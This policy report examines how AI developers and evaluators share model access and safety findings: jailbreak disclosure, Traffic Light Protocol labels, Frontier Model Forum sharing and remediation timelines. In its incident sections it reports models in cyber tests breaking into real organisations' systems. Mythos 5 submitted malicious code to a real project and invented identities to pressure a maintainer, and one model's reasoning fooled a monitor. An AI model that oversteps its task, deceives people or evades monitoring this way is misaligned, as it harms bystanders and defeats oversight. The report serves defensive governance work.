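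AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, requires "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever is being tested. The wording suits very different tests, but it leaves the evaluator and the developer to argue over what is sufficient. METR made more specific demands the day before Anthropic's October announcement, calling for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo meets the demand for openness fairly well but falls short on interviews.

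The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its members arrange outside assessments, but it recommends them only "where appropriate". Laws may eventually require more. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits. The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the US House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed outside evaluators. But an audit law helps only if auditors get access suited to the question they are investigating.

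### Choosing the least access that is enough

Each extra level of access gives the developer more to protect and usually takes longer to negotiate, so it makes sense to choose the level based on what the test has to show. OpenAI divides the claims that evaluations test into three groups: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how models compare. The studies inside companies add questions about training and internal systems. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each purpose.

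| Purpose of the test | Least access that suffices | Suitable set-up |
|---|---|---|
| See how a released product treats ordinary users | Public interface | Customer account |
| Check safeguards before release | The exact version and filters that customers will get | Private interface |
| Measure a dangerous ability | Safeguards-off access, with visible reasoning to help explain failures | Private interface |
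| Compare models from several developers | The same level of access and the same settings for every model | Private interfaces run by each developer |
| Look for an ability that the model may be hiding | Fine-tuning | Private interface, with training on the developer's servers |
| Find out whether training encouraged deception | Checkpoints, training data and records of the developer's corrections | Embedded evaluators |
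| Attack the developer's internal monitoring | Internal code, documents and staff, but not the weights | Supervised desk or embedded evaluators |
| Look for backdoors or study the model's internal workings | Measurements from inside the model; the weights only if remote tools can't provide these | Private interface with deeper tools, or embedded evaluators |
| Ask a closed model secret questions | Black-box access that hides the questions from the developer | Secure enclave |

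## Passing sensitive findings between members

After a test, the testers have to report the result to the people who can act on it, and their findings may need as much protection as the model did. Most public information about such exchanges between developers comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which describes its own channel in general terms. Computer security offers more evidence, because companies in that field have exchanged warnings for decades.

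### Why a finding can be dangerous to share

Some findings are also instructions for misuse. If a tester finds wording that gets a model to write attack code, the developer needs the exact wording to fix the fault, but an attacker could use the same wording to exploit it. The details are most dangerous before the developer fixes the fault.

A finding can also help a rival's sales team, and a series of failed attacks can show the rival's engineers which defences the tested model has.

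Other findings come from real conversations. A developer that sees a user ask for help with a pathogen may want to warn other companies, but the warning could include the user's name, employer or messages. Several companies may also close the user's accounts before learning that she is, for example, a vaccine researcher.

Withholding a finding is also risky, because one method may work on several companies' models, and the researcher who finds it may have no clear right to warn everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, examined the reward programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic accept jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Both programmes require a confidentiality agreement, and neither agreement clearly lets a researcher tell a second developer about a jailbreak.

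### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, all member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three categories of information, which the Forum set out in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
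| Threats | Attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, acting without human control |

Results of dangerous-capability tests fit best in the last category, which is also the hardest to square with competition law.

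Only member companies may take part in the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing so far. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, explains that recipients may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a developer may use a rival's jailbreak to generate training data that closes a known gap in its own safeguards. A ban on distillation in a testing contract could make a similar exception for safety work, though it would be just as hard to enforce.

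Before the agreement existed, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on misuse.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in February 2026, covers the first year of its members' information-sharing agreement. Members exchanged information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that a legitimate scientist and an attacker might both ask. It planned to try sharing information with frontier developers that aren't members.

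The May brief claims that the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it describes none of them. The Forum hasn't published the agreement, the number of findings exchanged, how quickly members must pass one on, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. One company could be supplying nearly everything while five others read it, and the public account would look the same. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel, which it could do without revealing any finding.

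### The exchange about distillation

The best-reported use of the channel is to counter distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models in breach of their terms of service. According to the full text in Hindustan Times, OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Most of the other details came from unnamed people.

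Copiers are hard for a single developer to spot because they spread their requests widely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which could pass for a busy customer's usage. If copiers divide their requests among three American companies, each company sees even fewer of them.

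The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made this argument in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They advised companies to compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the resellers that pass requests on to several models.

The Forum's categories can overlap. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, describes people who manipulated the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. The case involves both a vulnerability (the trick) and a threat (the people who used it). Another developer could repair its own model from a description of the trick without learning who the suspects were.

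According to the April report, uncertainty about competition law was limiting what the companies exchanged. Even so, distillation is about the easiest subject for rivals to cooperate on. The companies believe they lose customers when their models are copied, and reporting it doesn't embarrass them because they are the victims. Their cooperation on distillation is therefore weak evidence that they would be equally open about faults in their own models.

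### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May brief the Forum separates information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
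| Participants | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and other oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |

A single event can call for responding to the incident, reporting it to a regulator, and sharing findings with other members. Suppose one of Alder's AI agents leaves its practice network and damages a hospital's computers. Alder's engineers shut the agent down, and its lawyers report the damage to the regulator. Later, Alder's testers tell Brume and Selat how the agent got out.

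The distinction between sharing a finding with other members and formally reporting it matters most for near misses. If an agent finds a way out but a safeguard stops it, there may be no harm to report, yet other developers would want to check for the same gap. The Forum warns that companies will share less if telling other members triggers a legal duty to report. A testing contract can avoid part of this problem by treating sharing and reporting as separate steps, though it can't cancel a duty that the event itself creates.

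The Frontier Model Forum told a US government workshop in May that it takes no part in mandatory reporting, so its own channel can't replace reporting to a regulator. The Forum prefers narrow definitions of an incident and enough time for analysis, as one would expect, since its members would have to do the reporting. It reasonably fears that broad rules would bury serious cases under trivial ones. But a regulator that waits for a full analysis may hear about an attack too late to warn other companies. A short first notice followed by a longer report would meet both concerns.

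### Rules for handling a finding

A group first has to choose whether members exchange findings directly or through a central desk. Six companies that exchange findings directly need 15 links, one for each pair, and every link needs contacts and encryption keys. With a central desk, they need only six links. The desk can also notify everyone at the same time, hide the finder's name and notice when two members have found the same fault. However, it adds a step when a delay of hours may matter, and it becomes an attractive target for attackers if it stores every method. A compromise is for the desk to send the warnings and the finder to send the method straight to the affected developers.

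Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an industry-wide desk that would accept reports from anyone, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer at once. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, which sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's existing process, but the tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

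Each document needs a label showing how far recipients may share it. Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which has five labels.

| Label | Who may see it | Possible use in a testing group |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | The working method |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A description of the fault for repair teams |
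| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need it | Advice to hospitals that use an affected model |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not the public | General lessons for other testers |
| TLP:CLEAR | Everyone | The public summary |

The three agencies marked their distillation advisory TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may pass it on. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely than it allows has to ask the sender. The labels are a convention and don't stop a careless recipient from forwarding a file, so the contract should make them binding.

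The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) specifies who may see a document but not how much detail it should contain. For biological results, a group could add three tiers of detail. All members would get the verdict, the broad subject, and the numbers of questions and attempts. Safety staff at developers with similar models would also learn which type of safeguard failed. Only approved biologists at the affected developer would see the questions and answers. The middle tier needs the most care, because an attacker who reads a report naming the exact laboratory step where a model helped would know what to ask about.

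Deleting the name field isn't always enough to hide someone's identity, because a description such as "a virologist at a hospital in Tromsø" may identify one person. When the account itself is the evidence, as with distillation, companies can first compare scrambled versions of the account details and reveal the originals only if the scrambled versions match. The scrambling needs to include a secret key that outsiders don't have, because otherwise someone could scramble millions of likely email addresses and look for matches.

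The sender encrypts the file so that only the named recipients can open it, and signs it so that they know who sent it. A person at the receiving end should send back a dated receipt, because an automatic reply doesn't show that anyone has read the findings. Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and says he got only an automatic reply.

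### When Amazon found a fault in Anthropic's model

A US order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The order came after researchers at Amazon, a fellow Forum member, identified a possible jailbreak in Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly discussed it with US officials.

ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that Amazon went to Anthropic first, while the Miami Herald wrote that Amazon told the government before Anthropic. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). An official said that the two sides had already talked for hours that day. Still, if the source is right, Anthropic received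 a deadline without the information it needed to repair the fault.

Anthropic and officials also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Fortune (2026) reported, citing a source, that Anthropic considered it relatively simple and easy to achieve with other available models, but officials thought it unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. The models were available worldwide again after 19 days, according to the Miami Herald.

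An agreement on whom to notify first would have settled the first dispute in advance. The affected developer would normally hear before the authorities or at the same time, unless the law or an immediate danger required otherwise. Amazon was also Anthropic's largest investor, so even a company with a large stake in another's success may go to the government.

The severity dispute led to two draft scales for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anthropic published a five-level scale that scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. In November the Forum released its own draft, which scores nearly the same four things from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and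 advises against relying on the draft before then.

Both scales measure a jailbreak against tools that attackers already have, so its score can fall over time even if no one fixes it. Anthropic's example is a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, this would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same trick would score zero. A group should therefore record the date of each score. A score can also rise, because a method known only to a trusted tester becomes more dangerous if it leaks.

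Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new automatically gets the lowest grade. This is sensible, but the company made the same argument in June. A scale helps settle such a disagreement only if someone other than the affected developer does the scoring.

### One finding from discovery to publication

Suppose a fictional Norwegian developer, Fjell, has joined Alder, Brume and Selat. While checking whether models refuse hacking requests in Tamil, a tester at Selat finds a way to word them that gets all three developers' models to write working attack code. The contract lets Selat tell every affected member. The deadlines below are invented and run from the day of the discovery.

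| Step | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Day 0 | The tester saves the wording, model versions and settings, and tells the group's desk that a finding is coming |
| Verification | Day 2 | A second tester repeats the attack and checks that the code works |
| Labelling | Day 2 | The desk scores the severity, marks the method TLP:RED and marks the description TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| Limited notice | Day 3 | Named staff at all three developers get the warning in the same hour and confirm receipt within four hours |
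| Repair | Day 6, then day 33 | Developers block the known wording first and then repair the underlying weakness |
| Confirmation | Day 38 | Selat attacks the repaired models again |
| Public summary | Day 45 | The group publishes the type of fault, the dates and the outcome, but not the method |

During verification, the second tester makes 20 attempts on each model. The attack works 14 times on Alder's, nine times on Brume's and three times on Fjell's. The notice has to include these rates. If the attack's true success rate on Fjell's model is 15%, an engineer who tries it ten times has about a 20% chance of seeing only refusals and might dismiss the report.

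The developers receive the notice at the same time so that none of them can advertise its safety while the others are still exposed. Before the method leaves Singapore, Selat's lawyers check whether the attack code needs an export licence. If Fjell's contact doesn't confirm receipt within four hours, the desk telephones a deputy. A small developer may struggle to keep someone available at night. The Decoder reported that, after the June case, Anthropic was setting up a team to monitor its own jailbreak reports around the clock.

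Alder adds a filter within a day, but Fjell has to retrain its model and asks for two more weeks. The desk may grant one extension if the temporary block is working and Fjell explains the delay in writing. If the method appears online in the meantime, the timetable no longer makes sense, so the desk immediately tells all three developers, who may restrict the affected feature until they have a repair.

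Confirming a fix takes more attempts than finding the flaw did. Suppose Selat repeats the attack 20 times on Fjell's repaired model and it never works. The model has probably improved, but the attack could still have a success rate of almost 14%. Selat needs about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. It should also try reworded versions and other languages, since a filter may block only the original sentence. Finally, it should send some harmless Tamil requests to check that the model still answers them.

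The 45-day limit follows the CERT Coordination Center, which normally publishes a software flaw 45 days after the first report, even if there is no fix. Users can often protect themselves from a software flaw by switching off the faulty program. They can do less about a jailbreak that strangers use, so the group might publish that a fault exists without naming a model that is still vulnerable. But it should set a final date for naming the developer, or Fjell could keep asking for more time.

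### Whether members hold back

Members can free ride on each other's findings as they can on each other's tests. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), after the US government had encouraged industries to set up information-sharing centres. In their model, companies that share information can achieve the same security for less money, so everyone can gain. But each company does better still by using the others' information and withholding its own. Without an additional incentive, the agreement breaks down and companies spend too little on security.

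Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose concluded in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005) that sharing such information is worth more to companies whose products compete closely. Both studies use mathematical models, so they identify incentives but don't measure how often companies withhold information.

For AI, the evidence is mostly testimony. The Forum's brief warns that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits over written warnings also discourages developers from acknowledging reports. The unanswered report to xAI fits this explanation, but a shortage of staff to handle reports would explain it just as well.

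Companies request legal protection more often than any other remedy. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from certain lawsuits when they share signs of an attack, provided they first remove personal details unrelated to the threat. It also exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. The government built a system for exchanging these signs automatically, but in 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the volume shared had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022. Officials attributed much of the drop to one federal agency that stopped contributing. Legal protection may therefore be necessary but not sufficient, and an exchange that relies on one large contributor can shrink sharply if that contributor leaves. Congress wrote the act for attacks on computer systems, so it may not cover methods of getting around a chatbot's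 refusals.

Anonymous reporting has a good record in aviation. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintended violation if the pilot reports it promptly. But there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only six companies in the Forum. If the other five learn of a fault in a model that only one company sells, they know which company the report concerns. Anonymity therefore protects a member that reports a fault in someone else's model better than one that reports a fault in its own.

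Under reciprocity, members who don't share findings stop receiving them. Suppose preparing a finding for others takes one unit of effort, and each finding a member receives is worth three units of effort to it. In a year, Alder finds eight faults, and Brume and Fjell find one each.

| Member | Cost of preparing its findings | Value of findings received | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 | 6 | −2 |
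| Brume | 1 | 27 | +26 |
| Fjell | 1 | 27 | +26 |

Threatening to cut off Brume or Fjell would work, but Alder would be better off if it left. The others could easily persuade it to stay by helping to pay for preparing its findings. So if the best-resourced developer also finds most of the faults, strict reciprocity fails with the member the group most needs to keep.

A group that cuts off a member should still send it urgent warnings to protect that member's users. The group could also publish how many serious findings each member has passed on and how quickly it fixed serious flaws in its own systems. The group should weight the count by severity, because otherwise a company could improve its record by reporting dozens of trivial jailbreaks.

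## Keeping the channels secure after they are set up

Channels for access and findings become less secure over time unless someone maintains them. Testers change jobs, keys meant for one week keep working for months, and engineers change a practice network between runs. Several failures that developers disclosed in 2026 involved a setting or an account that nobody had checked.

### Recurring tasks

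No rival developers have published a timetable for this work, so the intervals in the table are only illustrative.

| Task | When | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the people with access | Before the first test, then monthly | Both sides approve the same list |
| Expire keys | At the end of each test, or after 14 days if that comes sooner | Developer |
| Limit use | Before each test, with a daily look at alerts | Developer, after agreeing the limit with the tester |
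| Compare logs | Weekly during a test and once at the end | Both sides |
| Remove leavers | On the person's last day | Tester reports it, developer closes the account |
| Confirm deletion | Within 30 days of the end of an agreed review period | Whoever held the data, in writing |
| Check the test environment | Before every run and after every change | One person from each side |
| Rehearse a shutdown | Before the first test, then every three months | Both sides, who time it |

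Short-lived keys limit the damage from a leak. A key stolen at a random point in its life will keep working for half that life on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and one week for a 14-day key. Automatic renewal saves work but removes most of this benefit, unless someone first checks that the owner still needs the key.

Each side's logs show only part of what happened. The developer's servers record the requests that reach the model, and the evaluator's systems record the requests its staff sent. Suppose Alder, the fictional American developer, counts 12,000 requests from the account of Selat, the evaluator in Singapore, but Selat's log shows 9,000. Someone else may have sent the other 3,000, and neither company could have noticed this from its own log.

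Having fewer accounts is also safer. In spring 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing (always-on) access to systems holding model weights or customer data, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Shutdowns need rehearsing because the mechanism may fail. Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September 2026 and that the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. A rehearsal should therefore include the manual method and the people who would have to use it at night. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to take two models offline in June, and that is a reasonable upper limit for a drill.

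### Access through a contractor

The clearest 2026 case of unauthorised access through a partner involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. A small group in a private online forum accessed the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

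The group kept using Mythos regularly, though not for hacking. It showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the intruders had reached its own systems.

Anthropic has not said whether it noticed the intruders before the press did. The intruders could still demonstrate the model to a reporter, so nobody had cut off their access by then. The case involved a real worker's credentials, so a list of approved testers alone would not have stopped them. Limiting where each account can connect from might have helped, as might comparing the account's activity with the contractor's work schedule each week.

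### Tests that reached real organisations

Irregular is an Israeli company with about 45 employees that tests models' hacking ability for several large developers. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests involving Irregular. Broadly, the test environment was connected to the internet when it should have been isolated. One fictional target also had the same name as a real website, so some models attacked the real one.

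These incidents did some real harm, though it was limited. In Anthropic's most serious case by impact, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) cites a report that Meta's model altered the internal environment of the company it broke into.

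Accounts differ on who ran Anthropic's tests. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* said that Irregular conducted them, while Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that they were run "with" Irregular. In its September assessment, Anthropic said that it regularly runs these evaluations before a release and that an outside partner built them. The two companies therefore seem to have shared the work, with Irregular supplying the environment and Anthropic the model and its instructions.

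That division helps explain the mistake. Anthropic's instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment gave it access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two and says that neither knew the connection was open. Either could have found it by checking for internet access before the run.

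Irregular attributes the problem to a single test scenario that several customers used. This probably refers to the scenario with the duplicated name, because Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different scenarios. The open connection was the wider fault, and correcting only the name would not have fixed it.

### Who noticed, and when

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had broken into real systems. By the end of July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

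Before this, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests had run. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the attacks usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary security software flags most of what a model is supposed to do in a hacking test. However, an isolated environment should have no outside connections, so counting them would have been easier than checking the model's behaviour.

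Even Anthropic's large review missed a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January. The company found it in August while collecting records for METR to examine, then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. Anthropic could find the January case only because it still had the records seven months later. This is another reason for a testing contract to let members keep a sealed copy of their records for a fixed period before deleting them.

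The developers also took different amounts of time to tell the public.

| Developer | When it learned of its first case | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

The dates for Meta and Google rest on Irregular's statement that it told the affected developers in late July, as reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin points out that the public heard about a series of separate escapes when there was largely one problem at one supplier. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

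Irregular said it had timed its own account out of respect for its customers' disclosure processes. Confidentiality is a fair reason not to name clients, but Irregular could still have said how many were affected. A shared testing effort should set a deadline for its evaluator to publish such a number.

### What the two companies changed

Irregular disabled the scenario and cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It plans to recheck each environment before every run, because someone may register a real website under a fictional company's name after the test is written. It also plans to agree with customers in advance on how to share records after an incident.

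Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- Isolate the environment from the internet by default, verify this before every evaluation, and keep the keys to the model outside the environment.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that can't finish is more likely to look for a target elsewhere.
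- Tell the model what it may and may not do, instead of describing the environment.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes beyond its task.

The third rule follows from the July cases. The models were told "You do not have internet access," which was false and gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied when the connection was open.

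Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had taken harmful actions to finish the task. One of its new monitoring programs would have missed the most worrying case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A shared effort should therefore not rely only on monitors that read a model's reasoning.

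### A similar failure at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute had a different kind of failure in July. It had deliberately switched on internet access so that models could download tools as a real attacker would. The instructions listed the networks the models could attack, but didn't explain how the models could use the open internet. The institute counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test. OpenAI (2026) attributed two of them to its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to another developer's model.

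Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the other model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. An environment that has been safe with one model may therefore be unsafe with the next, so testers need to recheck it when the model changes.

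The institute detected the activity much faster than Anthropic or Irregular had. The evaluation began on 25 July, the institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. But the institute didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days later. Irregular told OpenAI about its case only two days after Anthropic alerted Irregular. Good monitoring doesn't guarantee a prompt warning, so a contract needs separate deadlines for detecting an incident and reporting it.

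In one of the 19 events, GPT-5.6 Sol also used a login token that another developer's model had left in public view. Each run should have its own credentials that expire when the run ends, especially if models from several developers are tested in the same exercise.

### One shared evaluator or several

A shared evaluator saves developers work, but the Irregular cases show the drawback, since one company's mistake affected four developers.

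Suppose four developers need hacking tests, and any evaluator has a 10% chance each year of making a serious mistake that affects all of its clients. If the developers share one evaluator, there is a 10% chance each year that all four are affected and a 90% chance that none are. If they use four separate evaluators whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all four are affected falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is affected rises to 34%. In both cases, an average of 0.4 developers are affected each year.

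Separate evaluators therefore mainly protect the group from losing all its hacking tests at once. They cost more, and they may make the same mistakes if they use the same software or hire from the same few teams. They can fail too. ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular had no part in OpenAI's Hugging Face breach or in an incident with the Kimi model, which involved a different evaluator.

A shared evaluator can also spread a warning faster. Once Anthropic had told Irregular about the open connection, Irregular could check its other customers' tests and alert them. If each developer had used its own evaluator, Anthropic's discovery might not have reached the other developers until Anthropic published it.

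Most groups would do well to share the practice network but have a second organisation check its isolation before each run. In the example, a check that caught 80% of serious mistakes would reduce the risk to all four developers from 10% to 2%, at far less cost than three more networks. The group would also need to allow time for the check. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, which leaves little room for one.

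Hiring several evaluators doesn't provide this protection if each has a different job. According to ITPro, OpenAI's November agreements give four evaluators separate tasks. That adds expertise, but if one of them makes a mistake, the others may have no reason to look at the same system.

### Stopping access and restoring it

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It resumed internal tests fairly soon but kept external tests of unreleased models on hold for "several weeks", according to Reuters. The company announced on 31 August that the external tests had resumed, so their pause lasted at most 39 days.

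Anthropic stopped before it knew how serious the problem was, and it made new safeguards a condition of restarting. Both decisions were sensible, but Anthropic made them alone. It also hasn't said whether anyone independent confirmed that its testing partners now follow the rules. In a consortium, an evaluator that disagreed with such a pause would need to know who could end it and on what evidence.

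If a developer keeps to its release date while external tests are paused, it will have less outside evidence about the model. The contract could therefore require the developer to delay releasing any model whose external hacking tests are paused.

It can take much longer to restore access than to remove it, especially for foreign members. Within about two weeks of the US order of June 2026, Anthropic regained permission to give selected organisations access to Mythos (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). At first, Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved US organisations. Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access in late May, but ENISA didn't receive it until September, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The US order and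 disagreement over the type and scope of access both contributed to the delay.

By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not test. Anthropic also decided not to submit it to the UK institute before release, although the institute had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original. A right to test one version can therefore become much less useful within months. An agreement should specify whether it covers later versions and how soon testers will get them.

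When access returns, the group should issue new keys and reconfirm the list of testers, because people may have left during the pause. It can then run a short, harmless test to check that the limits and logs still work.

### Warning signs

Few outsiders can inspect a private channel directly, but an auditor or a company thinking of joining can ask for simple facts about it.

| Warning sign | What it may mean | What to ask for |
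|---|---|---|
| Accounts that nobody has used for weeks | The list of testers is out of date | The date when someone last removed an account |
| Shared credentials | Logs can't show who did what | The number of testers and the number of accounts |
| Late deletion notices | The member doesn't know where all its copies are | Due dates and actual dates for the last three tests |
| Findings without acknowledgement | The contact has left, or nobody reads the reports | The time until a person confirmed receipt |
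| No test of revocation | Members only assume that they can cut off access | The date of the last drill and how long it took |

A single sign may have an innocent explanation. A specialist might use an account only twice a year, and a deletion notice might be late because of a dispute over the result. Several signs at the same member are more worrying, particularly if the member can't produce the dates.

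The public has to rely on what the companies publish. After Irregular published its account of the incidents, one critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because the post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and offered no way to verify them. Anthropic's July account was easier to assess because it gave the dates of the search, the halt and the first notices. Readers could work out that the affected organisations got their first warning three days after the discovery.

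A member's clean record is weak evidence unless the member explains how it looked for problems. Before 23 July, Anthropic had no known incidents of this kind, although the first had happened in January. An outsider should ask how many test records a member has reviewed, what it searched for, and whether anyone else has repeated the search.
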